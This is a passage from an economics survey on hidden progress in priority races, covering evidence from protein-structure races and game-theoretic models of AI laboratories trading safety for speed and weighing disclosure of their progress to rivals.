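Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If the rival always sped up after a warning, only 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, too few to make speeding up worthwhile. If it never did, the share would be 70%, enough to make speeding up worthwhile. With a moderate reward for publishing, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. This deters enough advanced laboratories to bring their share of warnings to 60%, where the rival is indifferent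 between speeding up and not.

A larger reward brings more warnings, and makes the rival speed up after more of them. Until the rival does so every time, the share of warnings from advanced laboratories does not change. Somebody who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, just as accurate as before, and miss the faster race. The effect on safety depends on the size of the reward. In the example, each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and each decision to speed up raises it by 4:

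| Outside reward for a warning | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident probability across all projects, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward for publishing, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely in this model, because a laboratory will warn only if the protection outweighs the danger from its rival's haste. This result depends on the laboratory bearing its share of both the harm that the warning prevents and the harm that the haste causes. If a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own customers while the faster race endangers strangers, warnings no longer always make an accident less likely. Without a reward, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, although Ding argues that the beliefs needed to sustain it are implausible.

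The rival's response also depends on whether it can still catch up. If the sender's lead were unbeatable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would be the most eager to warn. According to Ding, two other papers from 2026 examine disclosure that deters rivals: Kocourek and Kováč's *Revealing private information in a patent race* and Shao, Wu and Zhang's *Strategic disclosure in R&D races*. In Shao, Wu and Zhang's paper, a milestone shows both that a project is feasible and that its owner is further ahead, and firms announce it when news of the lead affects rivals more than news of feasibility.

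In Ding's example, a confidential channel to defenders works better than a larger reward, even if it reaches fewer of them and each report lowers the risk by only 2 points. When the channel is added to the case with a reward of 3.25, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. If it sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence, and the rival would be chasing only laboratories that were not ahead. The accident probability falls by 0.159 points instead of 0.024, provided the rival never learns of the confidential reports.

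## Evidence from races for scientific priority

The model of ideas maturing in secret predicts that researchers will let their work mature for less time, and so publish worse work, when a rival is more likely. It also predicts that they will hurry more when the loser keeps less of the reward. Testing either prediction requires finding the races, but a hidden race usually leaves no record. A researcher who loses may drop the project, and then nobody learns that two teams were competing.

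### How an archive reveals hidden races

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of them grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at the crystals and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Getting the first crystals, which depends largely on luck, roughly corresponds to the breakthrough, and improving them and refining the model is the maturation.

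Journals require authors to deposit each protein structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive hides the deposit, and even its existence, until the paper appears. If no paper appears, it releases the structure after a year. Every release carries the date of the deposit, so anyone can later see that two teams were working on the same protein, even if the loser never published.

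Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to identify races. They counted a team as scooped if a rival released a structure of the same or a very similar protein after the team had deposited its own but before the team's was released, so the loser had finished without seeing the winner's result. Leaving out near-ties of less than two weeks, they found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Competition must be more common than that, because the count leaves out teams that lost before depositing anything.

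In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both studied the enzyme P450cam bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, and Leiden followed a week later, probably unaware that it had a rival. Irvine's paper in *Science* drew 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. In the theory, the team with the earlier breakthrough publishes first if both teams are equally able, so these two probably differed in speed or patience.

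### What the loser keeps

On average, losing a race made a project 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published, compared with 88% of winning projects. Losing papers appeared in journals with an impact factor 0.19 standard deviations lower, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited. They were also 6 percentage points less likely to appear in one of ten leading journals, which published 32% of winning papers, and they received 21% fewer citations over five years. Losers therefore received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in many models of such races the loser gets nothing.

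Winners were somewhat more likely to come from highly ranked universities, which might explain part of the gap. But a forecast based on the teams' earlier records predicted only about 6% more citations for winners than for losers, and adjusting for the teams' characteristics hardly changed the results.

Most of the penalty for losing a race comes from editors and referees. Where both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but the gap fell to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Some losers published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, but 90% of those papers were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

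The loser's citations also depend on the length of the winner's lead. Losers who released within about a month of the winner lost no citations, while those who followed eight months later lost about half. Part of this loss may arise because weaker papers take longer to publish. If the lead itself causes the loss, however, the incentive behind unravelling is weak in structural biology, because a narrow win brings almost no advantage in citations. Researchers would still have a reason to hurry, because a loser forfeits more citations with each month of delay, but they would have less reason than in a race where the first claimant takes everything.

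However, citations to the losing paper alone understate what is at stake. Over the next five years, the losing authors received 20% fewer citations for their other work. Those early in their careers received 34% fewer and were 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences.

Teams that learned of the winner's structure before depositing their own had more opportunity to respond than teams scooped after depositing. They slowed down, taking about 1.4 years longer between data collection and release. They more often added further proteins to the paper or wrote about the protein's function instead of its shape, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. They received 28% fewer citations than the winners. The data include only teams that continued, so the average loss at this stage is probably larger.

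Scientists expect defeat to be much more likely and more costly than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The middle column below covers the most similar real races, in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was scooped soon after depositing:

| | All projects or races | Most similar cases | Biologists' expectation |
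|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped paper is published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |

Only 9% of the invited biologists replied, and they may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two structures of one protein. But the gap is large, and it matters for the theory because a researcher who can't see her rivals can act only on her beliefs about them, and the models assume that such beliefs are correct on average.

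In a worked example by Bobtcheff and colleagues, with one breakthrough a year on average, researchers wait 0.93 years if the loser gets nothing. If the loser gets only 21% less than the winner, they wait 3.5 years. If they believe the loser gets 59% less, they wait 1.5 years, and if they also think that rivals have breakthroughs three times as often as they really do, about half a year. These delays are not forecasts, because the growth and interest rates in the example do not come from structural biology, but they do suggest that researchers' mistaken fears could cause more haste than the competition itself.

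### Whether likelier rivals mean worse work

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examine whether competition lowers quality. In their model, researchers first decide how much to invest in starting a project. As in Bobtcheff and colleagues' race, a proportionally larger reward does not by itself change the delay before publication. But important projects attract more rivals, and the added competition shortens the delay. The model therefore predicts that work on the most important proteins will be the most rushed.

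To measure importance without hindsight, they predicted how often a paper on each protein's structure would be cited, using more than 4,000 characteristics of the protein, such as its species, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. It is a rough measure, explaining about 18% of the variation in actual citation ranks.

Quality is easier to measure in this field than in most. The archive calculates or checks several scores for every structure: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. These scores measure workmanship, and authors cannot inflate them. The archive also records the time from X-ray data collection to deposit, which serves as the measure of maturation. That period excludes the months spent improving crystals, so Hill and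 Stein treat their results on speed more cautiously than those on quality.

Among 16,215 first structures from university and industry scientists, about 6% of projects with low potential (the 10th percentile) ended in a race. The rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for projects with high potential (the 90th percentile). Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

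Controlling for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well, shrank the difference in quality by only about a tenth. This is some evidence against the explanation that important proteins are harder to solve. The difference in quality also persisted among projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't be the only cause. In that comparison, though, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

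Scientists with less reason to race provide a better check. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins and release the results. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. They lose less when a rival gets priority, so the comparison is also relevant to the second prediction, that people hurry less when the loser keeps more.

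These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while other scientists spent less time on the high-potential ones. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two patterns to competition. They estimate that competition speeds up high-potential projects by more than four months relative to low-potential ones and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

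Quality also fell with potential in the structural-genomics groups, by about 0.26 standard deviations over the same range. Either these groups feel some competition too, or important proteins are harder in ways that the size of the molecule doesn't capture. If the groups do feel competition, 0.4 understates its effect. But 0.4 could overstate the effect if structural-genomics groups find it easier to switch from a difficult protein to another one.

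Projects that ended in a race had almost the same quality as projects that did not. This is consistent with the theory, because in a hidden race a researcher who has a rival and one who only might have one are in the same position until somebody claims priority, so they should work equally carefully. Hill and Stein point out that the appearance of a rival is a poor measure of how much a researcher feared one. The raced projects took about five months less, possibly because the sample includes only the first structure released for each protein, and the winners of races tend to have been quick.

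Hill and Stein therefore also compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, probably because of their medical uses. Scientists finished work on them about two months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.2 standard deviations lower. The comparison isolates the effect of competition only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality. Judging by the available measures of size, they are if anything slightly simpler.

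In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish a project with promising early results. Some read that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10%, and the others that it was above 90%. The first group planned to take 17 months. The second planned to take 11, with slightly fewer quality checks (a score 3.4% lower). Cutting a third of the time while dropping almost no checks seems optimistic, and scientists may not like to admit in a survey that they would skip some. Among 8,237 researchers in ten fields, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them.

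These results support the direction of the first prediction but cannot confirm its size, because nobody has measured how fast a structure's value grows with extra work, or how often the rivals in a given race have breakthroughs.

The loss of quality can make a structure less useful for drug design. By a common rule of thumb, designing a drug around a protein requires X-ray data with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). About 35% of the first structures from scientists outside the structural-genomics groups do not meet this standard.

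Later teams eventually recover about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. Improving a structure usually requires new crystals and data, so much of the original expense recurs. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. For the upper figure, they attribute every repeat structure to racing, although laboratories also solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see it bound to a different molecule. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having the first structure a few months earlier.

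### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Bobtcheff and colleagues take their evidence on American mathematicians from *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012). Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States after 1992. They were stronger in some branches of mathematics than in others, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose research overlapped with the emigrants' to those whose research did not.

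The Americans with more overlap became less productive and less likely to write a "home run" paper, meaning one with an exceptional number of citations. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or to stop publishing.

Fear of preemption could explain some of this, but so could the newcomers' competition for a limited number of university posts and journal pages. An American who ended up at a lower-ranked university may have had more teaching and less time for research. Readers who turned to Soviet papers also had less attention for American ones, which would reduce citations even if the American papers were as good as before.

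A fall in the number of papers also fits the theory poorly, because haste alone gives researchers no reason to publish fewer results. To separate haste from the other causes, we would need to know how long the mathematicians worked on each theorem before publishing it, and mathematics has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank's dates.

### Whether seeing a rival's progress changes anything

All of this evidence concerns how likely it is that a rival exists, or how much someone loses by being beaten. No study seems to have tested whether people claim sooner when they can see a rival's progress by varying that visibility in a real race. Hopenhayn and Squintani's conjecture about industrial espionage therefore still lacks a direct test. The 2017 tightening of American drug-trial reporting rules came closest, but it revealed the results of finished trials, not how near a rival was to making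 a claim.

Laboratory evidence has the same gap. In Anderson, Friedman and Oprea's (2010) *Preemption Games: Theory and Experiment*, people played a race much like Lambrecht and Perraudin's, in which each player knew only their own cost. Competition drastically lowered the value at which players invested, and the player with the lowest cost usually won, as the theory predicts. But the experiment compared players who had rivals with players who had none, and did not include a version in which rivals could see each other's costs.

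In the early decades of structural biology, scientists would announce that they had crystallised a protein, and others would usually leave them alone to solve its structure. Hill and Stein note that if everyone follows this rule, there is no reason to rush, because the race ends once someone crystallises the protein. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, the custom broke down and scientists became secretive. Comparing structures from before and after this change would not isolate the effect of secrecy, though, because over the same period the number of rivals grew and those who announced first lost their protection.

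## Hidden progress when haste endangers everyone

A rushed protein structure wastes other laboratories' time and money, but they can solve the protein again. If haste causes a disaster that ruins every competitor, including the winner, nobody can try again. Several models of races for dangerous technologies, most of them written with AI in mind, include the risk of such a disaster in the payoffs.

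### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and K. The team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

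A working AI is worth 1 to its builder and 1 − η to each loser, where η is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at η = 1 a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success. Teams don't choose a date in this model, so haste means skipping precautions.

If two teams with η = 1 and K = 2 know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 wins half a percentage point more often, but it also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of all races it would have won anyway. At full safety these effects cancel. At lower levels a win is worth less, so the loss outweighs the gain.

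If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a precaution level of s = x/2, so weak teams take few precautions. The stronger team wins, but sometimes both are weak, and the average risk of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets s equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Its rival could then draw level only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. Leads are often small, so the average risk rises to 42%.

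With other numbers, the formulas can rank secrecy and openness differently:

| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (K) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities. The last row is an exception, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper. When K is small, cutting corners can make up for almost any weakness, so teams that know only their own capability take large risks. Openness at least lets a team with a clear lead be careful. At an enmity of 0.5, openness is safer than secrecy only when K is below about 1.67.

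Adding rivals usually increases the danger, but it can also reduce it. With private information, an enmity of 0.5 and K = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble.

In this model, total ignorance is never riskier than private or public information, but competitors could hardly choose to be ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. For rivals that can measure their own progress, the useful comparison is between private and public information.

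### When the stronger competitor can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoffs but add luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and the chance that a state wins is

1/(1 + e^(−δ × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between its score and its rival's. The number δ is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 99% of races when δ is 50, 65% when it is 6, and 52% when it is 1.

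Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on decisiveness (δ), the degree to which a small lead rather than luck determines who wins. Under openness, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. When luck matters more, close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so they restore most of their precautions. Under secrecy, the danger comes mainly from weak states that gamble, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck matters more. In the main example, with η = 0.9 and K = 1.44, openness is riskier than secrecy when δ is above 6 and safer when it is below.

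High decisiveness makes secrecy safer only if enmity and K are also large enough. The example is close to the boundary, because as δ grows without limit, the risks under secrecy and openness both approach 49.5%, the value given by Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. With a slightly smaller K, openness would be safer even in a race that the stronger state always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions matter, since a state that comes second may still have run dangerous tests. Each state then gets less safety from its own precautions. If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, η is 0.9, and both states' precautions count equally, the states take 45% fewer precautions than if only the winner's counted, unless they were already at full safety.

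The historical cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In both cases people overestimated a hidden rival, as structural biologists do when they guess their chance of being scooped. The model excludes such errors because its states know the true distribution of capabilities. If secrecy regularly leads rivals to overestimate each other, it is more dangerous than the model suggests.

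### Not knowing whether a rival has stopped

A competitor can also reduce the danger by stopping its work. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same fixed speed, so a firm's technology level is the number of years it has spent developing the technology. Each firm chooses when to stop permanently. It then keeps selling what it has built, and its profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's.

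While either firm is still advancing, disaster occurs at a rate h(T), where T is the more advanced firm's level of technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped advancing, there is no further risk. This is equivalent to assuming that disaster occurs if either firm reaches some unknown level of technology.

Each firm would like to be the first to claim, because that wins the prize, but the second to halt, because halting first lets its rival pull ahead.

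Suppose for now that each firm sees at once when the other halts. One of the paper's examples, with its rates taken as yearly, shows how far development goes. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows at 30% a year with its own progress. Its share is

e^(own level)/[e^(own level) + e^(rival's level)],

and the disaster rate is h(T) = 0.2e^(0.4T).

When the firms are level, one that advanced alone would raise its profit at a rate of 80% a year, with 30 points coming from the growing prize and 50 from the rival's customers. The disaster rate reaches 80% after 3.5 years, and the race does not continue past that point in any equilibrium. At that date, a firm that saw its rival halt would halt too, because further gains would no longer be worth the danger, so either firm can end the race by halting.

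Before that date, a firm whose rival halted would carry on alone for a while. A firm has the weakest incentive to carry on when its rival never got started, because it then has few customers left to win. Even that firm would advance for 1.9 years, so neither firm stops sooner in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms halt either together at the upper limit or at different dates before it. In this example, if everyone expects one particular firm to halt first, both halt at the upper limit.

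These limits are far from safe:

| | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for the firms if they could bind themselves to halt together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Earliest end of the race in any equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Latest end of the race in any equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms go past the date that would be best for them because each counts the customers it would win by continuing alone, but when both continue, neither wins any.

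The result also requires the danger to end when the firms halt. If reaching a level created a permanent danger, a firm would stop only once the growth of its profit fell to h′/(r + h), where r is the discount rate. In the example, this ratio never exceeds 40%, while the incentive to get ahead of a rival at the same level stays at 80%, so the upper limit disappears. Adding the same amount of danger at every level would then prolong the race, because firms would have less future profit to protect.

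### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's halt only after a random delay. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω years. A firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival has halted. If a firm halts first, it falls behind and the danger continues until the news reaches its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a simpler case in which a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year and its rival's lowers it by 25%. The disaster rate is a constant 1 a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The technology is so dangerous that both firms would gain by halting together at once. In years of current profit, the payoffs are:

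| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both halt now | 10 |
| Neither ever halts | 1.18 |
| One halts now and its rival never does | 0.74 for the firm that halts |

A firm that halts first, against a rival that will follow when it hears, gets

0.74 + 9.26ω/(ω + 1.35).

This equals 1.18, the payoff from racing forever, when ω is 1/15. If the average delay is longer than fifteen years, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever halts and disaster is certain, although halting together is also an equilibrium. The threshold is this long only because the example makes halting so valuable. With an average delay of fifteen years, news arrives before disaster only about 6% of the time, which is just enough to make halting worthwhile.

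With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends the race, though the firms may overshoot the date at which they would have stopped under perfect visibility. Each would still like to be second, but the second firm has an advantage only until it hears the news, so the gain from holding out is proportional to 1/ω. While both wait, each loses a fixed share of its profits per unit of time. A small gain doesn't justify a long wait, so the average overshoot is at most of order 1/ω.

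With these numbers, the proof holds only if news takes less than twenty days on average. If it takes a week on average, the overshoot is at most about five months, and if it takes a day, at most about fifteen days. The bound is loose, so the true overshoot may be much smaller.

### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

Perfectly rational rivals are easy to coordinate with, so Fudenberg and Koh let each firm doubt that its rival is rational. With some probability, which they call trust, the rival is rational and has the payoffs above. Otherwise it never halts. They call such a firm crazy, but a firm that sincerely thought the danger negligible would behave the same way.

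In the example, with news taking two years on average, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is below 8.7%. Between 8.7% and 17%, rational firms may halt together at once, or they may never halt because neither will go first. Above 17%, halting first becomes worthwhile when the rival seems too likely to hold out, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever. At 50% trust, they can do so at most 4.4% of the time.

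Trust this low is sufficient because halting together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The exact percentages therefore matter less than how they change with the speed of detection:

| Average delay before news | Trust needed to halt together | Trust needed to halt first | What a trust of 8.3% can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | Halting together |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | Nothing, so disaster is certain |
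| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Nothing, so disaster is certain |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | One firm halting first |

Suppose both firms are meant to halt today, but one keeps going until it confirms that the other has halted. If the rival is the kind that never halts, continuing keeps the firm from falling behind, a gain of 0.44 (1.18 minus 0.74). If the rival has halted, continuing needlessly prolongs the danger, a loss of 5.9 when news takes four years to arrive and 4.5 when it takes two.

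At a trust of 8.3%, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the rival never halts, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss from it is less than 11 times 0.44, or about 4.8. With a four-year delay the loss is larger, so both rational firms halt. With a two-year delay the loss is smaller, so each would wait for the other, and the plan to halt together fails.

Halting first becomes worthwhile when news arrives faster still. If the rival is rational, halting first is worth 3.5 more than racing forever when news takes a year and 5.1 more when it takes six months, and only the second figure exceeds the threshold of 4.8. Fast enough detection therefore restores halting, but now one firm halts first and the other follows.

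That recovery is fragile because, at a six-month delay, a trust of 8.3% barely exceeds the requirement. At that delay, two rational firms could still race forever up to 90% of the time under the theorem. Even with instant detection, the limit at this level of trust is 30%, so better monitoring can't fully make up for the belief that a rival will never stop.

### Capability that rivals see only later

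In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms slow down and speed up whenever they like, rather than only halt for good. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can avoid all danger by pacing, which means advancing together at speed g.

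Suppose again that a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 25%. Suppose also that safety advances at half the top speed, and that disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever a firm is ahead of safety. Profits grow 12.5 percentage points a year faster when both firms race than when both keep pace with safety. If the disaster rate is below 12.5% a year, the firms will not keep pacing even when each sees everything the other does. A firm that paces while its rival always races gives up 25 percentage points of profit growth a year, so racing at all times stops being an equilibrium of the visible race only when the disaster rate is above 25% a year. Between 12.5% and 25%, the firms may either race or pace.

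The paper then hides recent progress. A firm's internal capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only after a fixed lag. A firm can speed up secretly for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival can never close. With a discount rate of 30%, the formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Disaster rate while ahead of safety | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
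|---|---|
| 10% a year | None, even if everything is visible |
| 15% a year | 1.2 years |
| 20% a year | 4.5 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any lag |

Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Openness doesn't lead the firms to pace when the danger is small, and they can keep pacing without it when the danger is large. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

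The lag may be more harmful than it appears in this model, which assumes that progress is certain. Under that assumption, once the lag has passed, each rival can tell whether the other sped up. If advances came at random, as in the race between battery makers, a rival that had broken an understanding to go slowly could attribute its progress to luck.

The model also assumes that internal systems are harmless until they are deployed. If they were dangerous from the start, secret racing would be less rewarding, but it would expose everyone to the danger before the rival could see it.

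Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. This follows from the model if both firms do it. If only one firm revealed its progress, it would only help its rival respond, and it still could not see the rival's progress.

### Sharing the findings themselves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the effect of publishing everything, which gives rivals a laboratory's results as well as showing them that it has advanced. In the paper, several AI laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

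In the main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of disaster on the way is 75%. If the laboratories followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of disaster would fall to 6%.

Gan measures the difference by how much another month of delay must reduce the cumulative disaster hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because it just offsets the loss from waiting. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083. Part of the gap arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, but most of it comes from the fear of losing the prize.

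If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each laboratory's research would also advance the whole industry and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion. A laboratory deciding whether to speed up would then face the same trade-off between gains and dangers as the whole industry, and would choose the same pace as under the common rule.

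Gan names three ways real publication falls short. A delay before publication restores part of the head start, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic ones publish. The model leaves out foreign rivals, although they could undo the result by using the findings without contributing any of their own.

The size of the effect depends on assumptions that Gan chose for illustration. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and then sets the sharpness of the contest for the prize to match. The laboratories' payoff also excludes what they earn from customers along the way. This is one reason the common rule would cut research to 0.06% of computing power, a level that no company with customers waiting for a better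 product would find attractive.

Safety requirements reduce the risk of disaster much less if they don't also control speed. In Gan's model, when every laboratory has to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also sets the pace.

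### Why openness helps in some races and harms in others

These results seem to conflict with each other and with Hopenhayn and Squintani's conclusion that visible progress brings earlier claims. Most of the conflict disappears once the models are set side by side:

| Model | What rivals may not see | What a competitor chooses | Who bears the harm of haste | Effect of openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
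| Hopenhayn and Squintani | The state of unclaimed work | When to claim | Competitors, through a less valuable prize | Earlier claims |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | How many precautions to take | All teams | More danger if enmity or K is large enough |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability | How many precautions to take | Both states | Less danger unless small leads are decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has halted | When to halt | Both firms | An earlier end if trust is high, but sometimes a failure to halt if it is low |
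| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Recent progress | How fast to go | Both firms | Pacing becomes easier |
| Gan | The content of findings | How much research to do | All laboratories | Slower research if publication is immediate |

In a race where competitors stop by claiming a prize, one that sees its rival's progress learns how soon it could lose everything. If stopping instead means halting work, a competitor that sees its rival stop learns that it can safely stop too. The same company can be in both positions, since it claims when it releases a product and halts when it decides not to train a more powerful system. Publishing how close a product is to release could therefore speed up releases, while publishing proof that training has stopped could help rivals stop.

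A release can also give rivals information about the danger. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can cause firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, as drug companies seem to do with each other's trials, and competition then leads to too little deployment.

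The models of shared danger all make the optimistic assumption that competitors lose everything they have at stake in a disaster, which gives each firm a selfish reason to be careful. If half of all disasters in the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin* harmed outsiders but not the firms' profits, the firms would act as if the disaster rate were half as high. With perfect visibility, the latest date at which they could halt would move from 3.5 years to 5.2, and the chance of a disaster by then would rise from 78% to 97%.

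Even firms that bear the harm may race against their own interest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They find that once the market is large enough, firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

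## AI laboratories unsure of their rivals' readiness

An AI laboratory knows which systems its rivals have released, but usually not what they have trained since. It has to decide when its own next system is ready without knowing whether a better one is about to appear elsewhere. The terms of the theory have natural equivalents here, both for products and for the mathematical results over which laboratories also compete:

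| Term | New AI system | Mathematical result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | A trained system good enough to replace the best one on sale | A proof that works |
| Maturation | Testing, safety work, making the system cheaper to run | Checking and explaining the proof |
| Claim | Public release | Posting the proof |
| Prize | Revenue until something better appears | Credit, and evidence of what the laboratory can do |
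| Loser's payoff | Revenue from a later release | Shared credit, if the second proof comes soon enough |

A model with a single breakthrough suits a race to find a proof, which either works or doesn't. It suits AI products less well because they improve gradually, and more training can nearly always make them better. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, in which improvements accumulate, describes these products better.

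Some maturation work, such as making a system cheaper to run, raises the laboratory's own profit, while other work, such as testing whether the system could help somebody build a weapon, mainly protects outsiders. A laboratory that cared only about profit would skip such tests even without a rival. For one that also cares about outsiders, each week of testing still carries a greater risk of being preempted when a competitor may be close.

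### What rivals can see

AI laboratories roughly fit Hopenhayn and Squintani's assumption that rivals know each other's resources but not their results. Data centres are hard to hide, hiring is easy to follow, and the firm Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every widely available system, but none of this shows how good an unreleased system is.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has seen some of what rivals cannot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal systems, along with private information about the pace of progress. METR expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a system completes with a given probability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for that period:

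| | Best public systems | Companies' internal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed half the time | about 12 hours | 16 hours or more |
| Tasks completed 80% of the time | about 1.5 hours | 3 to 4 hours |

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. If horizons double every four months, a pace chosen here for illustration, the internal systems were at least seven weeks ahead on the first measure and four to six months ahead on the second. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert lists under April 2026, scored about 17 hours and 3 hours on the two measures, close to the internal estimates from a month or two earlier.

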